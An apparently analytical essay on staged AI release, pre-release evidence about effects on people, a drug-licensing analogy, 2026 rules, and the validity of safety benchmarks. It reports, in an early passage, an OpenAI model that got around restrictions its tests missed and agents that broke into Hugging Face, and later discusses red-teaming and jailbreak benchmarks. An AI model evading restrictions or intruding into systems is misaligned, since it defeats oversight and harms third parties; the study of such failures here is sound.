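According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to systems that could change the world. If that were right, developers would have to practise by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI explains its handling of GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, deployment helps safety because developers see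 how people misuse a model and society has time to adapt. If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may still limit it to trusted users or release only things the model has helped to make.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote the GPT-2 report, accused the company of rewriting its history. The 2019 documents support his accusation. In them, OpenAI defined staged release as a way to give people time to assess the models and evaluate the impacts after each stage, which is very close to what it now calls iterative deployment.

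Brundage's other complaint matters more for long-run effects. He argued that OpenAI's new statement favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A harm that takes two years to develop cannot produce such evidence during a short first stage, so a developer following that rule would always proceed.

OpenAI described its best example of learning from limited use in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It gave some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model got around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the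 bad actions and missed only minor ones. OpenAI restored limited access and concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

This is good evidence for starting with a small release. OpenAI found a failure that its tests had missed, and it could stop before the public had the model. But staff could find such failures quickly because they appeared in records of the model's actions. If a student gradually lost the ability to plan an essay, no such record would show it.

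Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim at a conference on 18 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report. He said that confronting reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, and described break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and elsewhere as part of a learning process. The claim that this is the only way is hard to defend, since developers also find and fix faults in tests before release. The break-ins show that early mistakes are not always minor.

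Later that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to set such limits in advance, because they can learn from mistakes only while people can still correct them.

### The pace of adoption and the case for resilience

Learning from use works best if effects arrive slowly enough for people to notice and respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive that slowly. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own pace. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society.

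In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They would study such bottlenecks and, where possible, ease them, in this case by asking how to make drug testing faster and more efficient.

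They also argue that well-behaved models are only one of the defences a society needs, and that resilience, the ability of people and institutions to withstand harm and recover from it, is "the most neglected" of them. For example, a school that has its students write some essays under supervision can still judge what they have learned, whichever chatbot they use at home. This works even for models the school has never heard of, including those with downloadable weights. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to the risks of advanced AI, which could show where such measures are missing.

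AI adoption is fast in some areas. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through critical US infrastructure faster than people can guard against its risks. Chatbots have reached almost a billion people within a few years. Students can change how they write essays within a term, but an examination board may need years to change its rules. Slow institutions may therefore cause harm as well as limit it.

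For staged release, slow effects are a mixed blessing. They give people more time to respond, but a short stage will miss them.

### What a staged release needs to count as evidence

Any release produces complaints and success stories, so to find out how a model affects people, a developer has to design each stage more like an experiment.

A developer releasing a model in stages should decide in advance which outcomes to measure. If staff check 100 unrelated measures at the usual 5 percent significance level, about five will seem to change by chance alone, and they can pick whichever they like. A developer worried about emotional dependence might commit to measuring how many hours a week users spend with friends.

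A study of long-run effects also needs a comparison group, because people may see less of their friends in winter whatever chatbot they use. A waiting list can provide one cheaply. Suppose 20,000 people ask for early access and the developer admits half of them at random. Six months later, researchers compare everyone admitted with everyone still waiting. They have to include people who were offered access and never used it, since dropping them would make the two groups less comparable.

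Smaller effects require larger studies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each group, or 1,600 if *d* is 0.1. But many of those waiting will use a rival chatbot. If 90 percent of the admitted group and 50 percent of the waiting group use something similar, the difference between the groups shrinks to 40 percent of its original size. *d* is then 0.04, and the study needs 10,000 people in each group, which is all 20,000. For harms that spread beyond the user, such as grades losing their meaning, researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns.

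A stopping rule sets out beforehand which result would halt the expansion, who decides, and what happens if the result is unclear. The developer might agree to pause if the admitted group spent at least an hour less per week with friends. Without such a rule, people who have spent months preparing a launch will be tempted to explain away bad results.

Finally, each stage has to last long enough for the effect to appear. There is no standard length, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A two-year stage would outlast most models. A developer could avoid this problem by staging the release of a feature that carries over from one model to the next, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations, and withholding it from the comparison group through several changes of model.

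GPT-2's release met these conditions only in part. At the start, OpenAI named the misuses it feared, and in May it listed factors it was weighing, including evidence of real-world use. It did not say how much misuse would be too much. In August it wrote that partners' findings or malicious use could change its plans, but it set no rule for when it would stop.

In one early Cornell study, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. This helps to show what a propagandist could do with the model, but not whether GPT-2 changed public beliefs. Each stage of the release lasted about three months, which was long enough to run surveys and watch forums but probably too short to detect a lasting loss of trust in news. The release gave fair evidence that unskilled people were not about to misuse GPT-2 on a large scale,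 but very little evidence about slower effects. Even so, GPT-2's stages were much longer than the few days OpenAI planned between releasing GPT-6 Astra to its first users and to paying subscribers.

### Users as test subjects

Learning from use raises an ethical objection. People who join a medical trial hear about the risks, agree to take part and can leave. Someone who opens a chatbot to finish her homework may not realise that the company is still finding out whether it is safe for her. If she is 14, her consent would carry little weight even if she knew.

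Defenders can reply that every new product teaches its maker something once people use it, and that delay harms the people it would have helped. Altman takes a similar view of AI in general, arguing that the world should put up with some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them (reported in Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*).

Large benefits may justify a release, but they do not replace consent, and those harmed are often not those who benefit. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-assisted scam may never have used a chatbot. Developers can at least tell early users that they are joining a trial stage, explain what it measures, let them return to an older model, and keep children out until later. No company can ask every bystander for permission, which is a good reason to give a public body some say over releases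 that put bystanders at serious risk.

The objection applies more strongly to an ordinary launch than to a well-designed staged release. Both expose users to risk, but an ordinary launch exposes more of them at once, and without a comparison group the developer may never learn how the model affected them.

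## The case for requiring evidence about people before wide release

When a developer bases its release decision on tests of the model, or releases the model in stages, the public gets it unless somebody finds a serious problem. Some people think developers should instead have to show, before wide release, that a model's effects on people are acceptable.

Proponents of this requirement want evaluators to measure effects on people as well as the quality of a model's text. They also want the developer to bear the burden of proof, so that a lack of evidence counts against release. Many researchers accept the first demand without the second. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Assessing Large Language Models*, Saffron Huang writes that people care about a model's impact rather than its outputs in isolation, and that judging AI companions will require randomised trials of their psychological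 effects. But Huang also thinks evaluators focus too much on the period before release and neglect what happens afterwards.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, sets out how studies of people could fit alongside tests of models. It starts from a lesson of safety engineering. Engineers once checked each component of a machine separately and judged the whole machine by the combined results. That method works badly for complex systems in which people and software affect each other.

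Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the context in which a system is used. Capability evaluation covers the model and its parts, including its outputs and training data. Human interaction evaluation covers the system's effects on the people who use it. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

Testers measure misinformation at the capability layer by counting how often a model produces false statements, for instance by checking its answers against Wikipedia. But false content does not always mislead people. A video of a cat scuba diving won't fool anyone, while a slightly wrong paragraph about a medicine might fool many people.

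At the human interaction layer, researchers test whether people believe the false content. They can ask participants to tell true items from false ones, or measure beliefs before and after a conversation with the model. They also have to check whether people stop believing things that are true. Remedies need testing here too, because there is evidence that labelling some items as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones.

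At the systemic layer, researchers look for changes across a population, such as falling trust in the news or a growing share of false AI-generated text online. One study that Weidinger and colleagues cite compared places with different levels of access to an AI system, looking at activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

Weidinger and colleagues say that researchers can anticipate harms to society before release but can measure them only once people are using the system, because the harms take time and wide use to develop. Before release, a developer can offer forecasts, studies of comparable technologies and small pilots. But pilots can mislead. If one school gives its pupils an excellent chatbot, they may win more university places, but that advantage would disappear once every school had the chatbot. No developer could satisfy a rule that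 demanded measured effects on society before release, so a workable requirement has to concentrate on how people interact with the system.

Requiring evidence about people before wide release would still be a big change. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) summarises their group's survey of existing safety evaluations, of which 85.6 percent were about capability, 9.1 percent about human interaction and 5.3 percent about systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the survey to more than 200 evaluations and found the same concentration, which it attributes partly to habit, since AI developers know and like automated benchmarks. The search ended in December 2023, and the shares may well have changed since. But many of the newer tests of wellbeing, including OpenAI's tests of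 emotional reliance, still score the model's replies and so belong to the capability layer.

Weidinger and colleagues' framework also gives the main responsibility for producing evidence about capability to the model's developer, about human interaction to the company that builds the product, and about systemic impact to governments and other outside groups. A company such as OpenAI, which makes both the model and the chatbot, would be responsible for the first two. It would be unreasonable to make that company prove what its chatbot will do to a country's schools, and probably unwise to rely on its answer.

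### A checklist of social impacts

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) lists what an evaluation should cover. Thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government drew up the framework in two workshops. Thirty more researchers built on it at a conference in 2023, and contributors spent a year reviewing the existing tests in each category. The contributors include Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2.

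They put seven categories under the base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it:

- bias and stereotypes
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups
- privacy
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content

Five more categories can be evaluated only in society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Each category in the base system connects to at least one of these. For example, a model that works worse in Swahili than in English could widen inequality between speakers of the two languages.

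The list usefully covers people who are affected by a model but never use it, such as the workers who read violent text so that a filter can learn to block it. It is less useful for slow effects. The contributors define social impact as an effect "along any timeline", but they concentrate on harms that are measurable and either already documented or a direct consequence of current methods. That focus is sensible for a standard set of tests, but if a regulator made the list a condition of release, a developer could complete every item and still know nothing about a harm that takes two years to appear.

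### Training for the next reply

Putting the burden of proof on developers is fair only if there is some reason to suspect harm. Nobody expects a company to run a trial before selling a new pencil, because there is no reason to think the pencil is harmful.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, give a reason to require evidence about people before wide release. Companies reward chatbots for replies that human raters prefer. A separate model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that this model scores highly. The raters judge each reply immediately, and nobody asks how it affected a user months later. The paper calls this narrow focus "alignment myopia".

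Suppose one reply benefits a student by three points today but sets him back five points over the next year, because he learns nothing. Another reply benefits him by two points today and does no harm later. Training on today's ratings favours the first reply, even though it leaves him two points worse off overall and the second would leave him two points better off.

Denton and colleagues describe this conflict in four parts of wellbeing, which are thinking, relationships, emotions, and sense of identity and control. A companion chatbot may relieve a user's loneliness tonight but, over months, leave them less patient with friends who are sometimes tired or cross. The paper also describes lasting benefits. Someone who practises a difficult conversation with a chatbot may go into the real one with more confidence.

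The paper reviews other people's work, including a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise. It does not isolate the effect of the training method, and Denton and colleagues say training is only one cause of the risks they describe. The evidence it reviews is enough to justify looking for harm, but it doesn't show that a particular chatbot is harmful.

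They also draw a lesson from recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Companies first trained these systems to win clicks. Many switched to longer-term measures when they saw that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted over time, but the new measures were ones such as whether users kept coming back. A person can come back every day because of a habit he regrets. A regulator that asked chatbot companies for "long-term evidence" without saying what to measure might well receive the same figures on how often users return.

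Somebody also has to decide what is good for users, who may disagree. To avoid paternalism, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that providers offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing, using delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. The user would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could always overrule it. But a lonely teenager who enjoys being flattered is unlikely to choose the coach, so an optional mode can't replace evidence about the standard one.

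Denton and colleagues want long-run evidence to shape training, and complain that it usually arrives too late. They do not ask companies to hold back models until that evidence is available.

### What a developer would have to measure

Researchers lack much of what such a requirement would need. Mitchell and colleagues list three gaps: measures of how people change as they use a model, records of conversations over long periods, and training methods that make use of both. (Two of the authors, Remi Denton and Roma Patel, also worked on the paper about alignment myopia, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view.)

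Mitchell and colleagues propose treating a chatbot as an intervention, like a course of therapy, and measuring its effects on the people who use it. Tested psychological questionnaires already exist for loneliness, dependence, mental effort and many other things. A developer could give them to participants at the start of a study, after three months and after a year.

Having a language model estimate the same scores from users' conversations would be far cheaper. Mitchell and colleagues see some promise in this but warn that such estimates are weak approximations. A user who never mentions being lonely may still be lonely. The questionnaires have faults too, including a Western bias, so results from volunteers in Ohio may be a poor guide to users in Lagos. People who know researchers are reading their conversations may also use the chatbot differently.

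The developer also has to decide what the participants should use. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that testing a model alone is not enough. They use "cascade" to mean the way the parts of an AI product affect each other, rather than effects that spread through society over time. In their example, an employee tells his company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. Another model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report.

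Each part might have passed its own test. The case is hypothetical and Neumann and Singh report no experiment, but it is a good argument for running trials on the finished product. The case also makes the burden of proof harder to assign, because one company may have trained the model, another may host it and a third may have built the chatbot, and usually none of them can see the whole system.

### The analogy with drug licensing

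Drug regulators have put the burden of proof on companies for decades. In 1960, an American company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, refused to approve the application because the company had not shown that the drug was safe. Within about a year, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children.

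A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases before approval and continues to study it afterwards. A homework chatbot could go through a similar process.

| Stage | Typical size and length for a drug | What the company learns | Rough equivalent for a homework chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, several months | Safe doses and immediate side effects | Adult volunteers use it for a few weeks |
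| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients, several months to two years | Whether the drug seems to work, and its common side effects | A few classes use it for a term |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients, one to four years | Benefits and harms compared with a placebo or an existing treatment | Researchers randomly assign some schools to use it for a year |
| Phase 4, after approval | Several thousand patients or more | Rarer and slower effects | Researchers follow the pupils after wide release |

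Even the drug approval system does not measure every long-run effect in advance. A patient may take a drug for 30 years after a two-year trial. The FDA may also approve a drug for a serious illness because it improves a surrogate outcome, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

Confirming that a drug works can take years after its approval. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, because fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023, after doctors had been prescribing the drug for 12 years.

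A regulator could approve a chatbot provisionally in the same way. It might accept a three-month trial showing that users still saw their friends as often as before, and require a two-year follow-up. But the company would probably have retired the model by the time the follow-up was complete, so it would lose nothing if the result were bad. The condition would have to apply to the company's later models too.

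### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Several reports have taken the comparison with drug regulation seriously. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes growing calls in 2023 for governments to examine AI before it reached the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) used the FDA as a guide for overseeing foundation models, the general models that many products are built on. *Certified Safe* (2024) urged governments to consider an approval system for the most advanced models, but set out several steps that should come first.

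The comparison with drugs explains well why a regulator might be needed. A student who gets one good outline from a language model cannot tell whether she is losing the ability to plan an essay, just as a patient cannot tell from one pill whether a drug will damage his liver. In both cases the company knows more than the customer and earns money only once the product is on sale.

The FDA's approach works less well for products without a definite purpose. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, dose and group of patients, while people use the same chatbot to write code, plan funerals and talk about their marriages. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that the approach suits specific applications best, and that applying it to foundation models may raise problems nobody can solve. By May 2024 the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified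 Safe*, but each has a stated medical use.

A regulator could therefore require trials only for products sold as companions or as tutors for children, but this would miss the many people who use general chatbots as companions. Drugs also get used for purposes the FDA has not approved, but a doctor considers the individual patient before prescribing them. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that developers of general systems imagine likely uses in detail and evaluate the riskiest first. A regulator could go further and require evidence about a use once it became common, even if the company had not intended it.

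Rapid change is a harder problem, because companies often replace a chatbot's model within months, whereas a drug remains the same molecule for decades. Drug and device regulators do have ways to avoid requiring every trial to be repeated. The maker of a generic drug usually has to show only that the drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. The maker of an AI medical device can tell the FDA in advance which updates it plans and which tests each must pass, and then make those updates without a new application.

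A chatbot company could likewise run one large trial and then show that each new model behaves like the one in the trial. This would work only if researchers knew which behaviours matter for a model's effects on people. Pharmacologists know that a drug's concentration in the blood is a good guide to its effect, but nobody has yet found a chatbot behaviour that is as good a guide to its effect on a teenager's friendships.

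The tests may not be ready for this role in any case. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), researchers interviewed 16 experts and reviewed the literature on evaluating foundation models. They concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe, and recommended that regulators have the power to block releases. But they ranked licensing last among three ways for governments to use evaluations, which they thought were more useful for now for exploring risks and investigating a particular company. This reservation is significant because the institute had itself proposed oversight modelled on the FDA seven months earlier. Tests of models have improved a good deal since 2024, but tests of effects on people are less developed.

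### What the rules require in December 2026

No major set of rules for general chatbots requires a trial on people before release, though the rules differ in how much they address long-run effects.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering them. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models have had to document them, inform the businesses that build on them, follow copyright law and summarise their training data. Companies with the most powerful models have further duties, which apply by default when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce all these duties with fines since August 2026.

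The EU AI Act covers long-run effects in principle, because its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health and to society as a whole. But the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives these effects less weight. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions public mental health only among the examples of other risks to consider. A company could therefore follow the code without studying how its model affects users over time.

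A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that lets the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a system closer to licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

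Thirty days is too short to observe a long-run effect. The government could still ask for longer studies that a company had already done, but outsiders can't tell whether it asks. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), officials would not disclose how the framework operates. The events of June show that a government can stop a release, and it could use the same power to require evidence about people.

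New York and California have gone further on companion chatbots, with laws that took effect in November 2025 and January 2026. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that they are not talking to a person. New York requires companies to repeat this notice every three hours during continued use. California requires them to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

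These laws address long-run effects to some extent, because they are based on the idea that long use can be harmful. They require companies to show users a reminder, but they don't require anyone to find out whether it works. A company complies even if a teenager dismisses the reminder and carries on talking.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots, before and after release. The orders covered long-run effects, but they only demanded information for a study and set no standard, so a company that had done no research on its users could say so and keep its chatbot on the market.

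### Schools that chose to wait

Some public bodies have decided on their own to put the burden of proof on AI. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

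They acted on thin evidence. Two months later, Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* reported that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in a Stanford review, about 3 percent, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

This does not show that chatbots harm learning in general, but a precaution can be justified without that proof if the risk is plausible and serious and the downsides of waiting are tolerable. Young children are still acquiring the skills that a chatbot might replace, and their schools can go on teaching as they did a few years ago. The case for waiting is weaker for 17-year-olds, who may soon need to use AI at work, and for pupils whose schools have no good alternative to an AI tutor.

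A complete ban also prevents the district from learning how AI would affect its own pupils, which the ban's supporters may overlook. Los Angeles could let randomly selected schools use a tutoring program that gives hints and practice, then compare their pupils with those at other schools after a year. Pupils would still use chatbots at home, so the trial would measure only the effect of using AI in school, but that is the part a district controls. The results would give the district a reason to end or extend the moratorium.

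### Delay, lost benefits and established companies

Opponents' first objection to a requirement is delay. A 12-week trial would last half as long as OpenAI plans to offer GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. But a company could develop its next model during the trial, so users would stay about 12 weeks behind instead of falling further behind with each model. A two-year trial would put them several models behind, which hardly anyone would accept. Trials before release will therefore have to be short, and their value depends on whether they can predict effects that take longer to appear.

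Delaying a release can also be dangerous. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in an obvious mental health crisis, so holding back a new model could leave a suicidal user with a worse one. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting companies make urgent safety repairs at once. They could also ask whether a new model is worse for people than the one it replaces, since a new model should not have to be harmless to replace a more harmful one.

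While a new model is in a trial, people can still use the old one, so they lose only the difference in benefit between the two. That difference may be small for someone who wants help with emails, but it would be much larger for the first product of its kind, such as a chatbot that could treat depression where there are no therapists. The FDA sometimes lets seriously ill patients have a drug before approval, and a regulator of chatbots could make similar exceptions.

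Officials may still become too cautious. If they approve a product that hurts people, the victims will appear in the news, but nobody can identify the people a delayed product would have helped. A fixed deadline for each decision would limit this tendency but not remove it.

The most difficult objection is that a requirement would protect the companies that already dominate the market. A trial with 2,000 participants at $200 each would cost $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but might bankrupt a company with five employees. If the rule covered only new products, it would also leave ChatGPT on sale while its rivals waited for permission.

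Regulators could apply the rule only to products with many users, including products already on the market. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under such a rule, a small company could launch without a trial and pay for one once it had grown. But by that point millions of people might depend on its chatbot, which is the situation Collingridge warned about. A lower threshold would protect more people but burden more small companies, and public money for trials would ease that conflict.

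No threshold would cover every model. Anyone can run a model with downloadable weights without asking a regulator, and some people would do so if the licensed chatbots seemed dull or out of date. A rule could still cover the companies that turn such models into products, and most teenagers would come across the models through those products.

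## Whether benchmarks measure the harm they name

Benchmark scores matter under every approach to release. Some developers use them to decide whether to release a model, and others use them to decide when to widen access. A regulator that accepted one human trial for several models would need them to show that each new model behaves like the one in the trial. The scores are useful only if they have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are named after. A benchmark can give consistent results when repeated and still lack construct validity.

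### From fake news to a number

A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot helps people spread fake news has to define that harm, write a set of prompts, set up a grader and compute a score, and each step can go wrong.

A definition of harm has to settle whether a model does harm whenever it writes a false story on request, or only when the story might fool somebody. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, and said it was false. The model did roughly what the user asked, but the headline would mislead nobody. Researchers often leave such questions open. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or let the grader decide what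 counted as harm.

A tester looking for something easy to count can also end up changing the definition of the harm. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues point out in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) that a benchmark may count replies that endorse a conspiracy theory, while the real worry is that such theories undermine democracy.

The prompts in a fake-news benchmark should cover the main ways people make fake news, and complying with them should be harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A model could therefore get a bad safety score for answering reasonable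 questions.

Prompts can also be too short to show whether a reply is harmful. Rauh and colleagues give the example of "They should all be killed", which sounds vicious unless the reader also sees the preceding sentence, which is about computer experiments with a bug in them.

Graders can fail even when the prompts are good. Wan and colleagues ran eight common graders on the same 1,040 replies and compared the results with one researcher's judgements. The simplest grader searches for refusal phrases and counts every other reply as harmful, so it would count the Tesla joke as harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 replies that the researcher considered harmful. Of those 35, 23 answered requests for misinformation, a category the tool doesn't have. The tool also flagged some refusals that mentioned bombs.

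Finally, the score depends on how the tester converts the grader's judgements into a number. One grader rated replies from 1 to 5. When Wan and colleagues counted every reply rated 3 or more as harmful, the rate was 4.6 percent, but when they counted only those rated 5, it was 1.3 percent. Averaging over several harms also hides how a model does on each one. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that HELM Safety, a collection of five benchmarks, reports a single average, and that two models with the same average can differ sharply on a particular behaviour. A model that readily wrote fake news could offset this in its average by being strict about weapons.

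### An audit of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, especially for alignment benchmarks, which test for qualities such as "harmlessness". Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from luck.

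About 12 percent of the benchmarks also relied entirely on convenience sampling, using whatever material was easy to get, and another 27 percent relied on it in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger ones. Similarly, a model's score on fake-news prompts collected from one English-language forum may be a poor guide to how it handles requests in Hindi.

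The audit covers published papers, so it does not show how good companies' private benchmarks are. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

Researchers can check a benchmark's validity by comparing it with others. Two benchmarks of the same harm should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks of different things should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes these comparisons for 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often agreed weakly with others of the same label, and some pairs of rankings did not agree at all.

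BBQ, a widely used test of bias, seems to measure reasoning ability as well. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. Many companies report only BBQ accuracy, so an improvement in a model's reasoning could be mistaken for a reduction in its bias.

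Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because a model may be biased against women in hiring without being biased against a dialect, or the reverse. But a buyer who sees "bias: 95 percent" cannot tell which problem the company tested for.

### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Two safety benchmarks may disagree because of their prompts or because of how they score the replies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated these causes in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, using five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. They split each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the grading model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. They then used every scorer on the replies to every set of prompts, which gave 25 combinations,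 including the five original benchmarks.

The study covered 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models, three were versions altered to stop them refusing requests, and six were versions trained further, for example for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked that same answer, so any disagreement between scorers came from the marking.

The scorers disagreed widely. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer, which counts almost anything resembling an answer as unsafe, marked 97 percent of the replies to its prompts as unsafe. For the same prompts, the figure was about 45 percent with StrongREJECT's scorer, 35 percent with HarmEval's and 29 percent with HEx-PHI's. It was 12 percent with JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details. A company could truthfully report almost any of these numbers as its model's rate of unsafe answers.

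Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was about 16 percentage points (0.155) across scorers and 10 (0.099) across prompts. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. They call this result suggestive because they tested so few models, and it may not hold for other benchmarks. Even so, a system card that describes its prompts carefully but its grader in one line may leave out the details that affect the unsafe rate more.

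JailbreakBench's scorer, which uses a strict threshold, gave the most consistent results across sets of prompts. HarmEval's prompts caused the most disagreement among scorers. Its makers selected them with a toxic-language detector, so many sounded nasty without asking for anything clearly dangerous to provide.

The choice of benchmark also changed which models looked safer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely distinguished between them. One chat model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, was always among the three safest, and two of the models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking was unstable, and a model adapted for finance ranged over nine positions. Developers can therefore use benchmarks to identify a very unsafe model, but may not be able to tell which of two fairly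 safe models is safer, which is what they usually need to know when comparing a new model with its predecessor.

Validity also differed by type of harm. If benchmarks measure privacy violations, different benchmarks should rank the models similarly on privacy. Those rankings should also be more alike than a single benchmark's rankings on privacy and on other harms, which may be similar only because the same scorer marked both. The table shows the average correlation for each comparison, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

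| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
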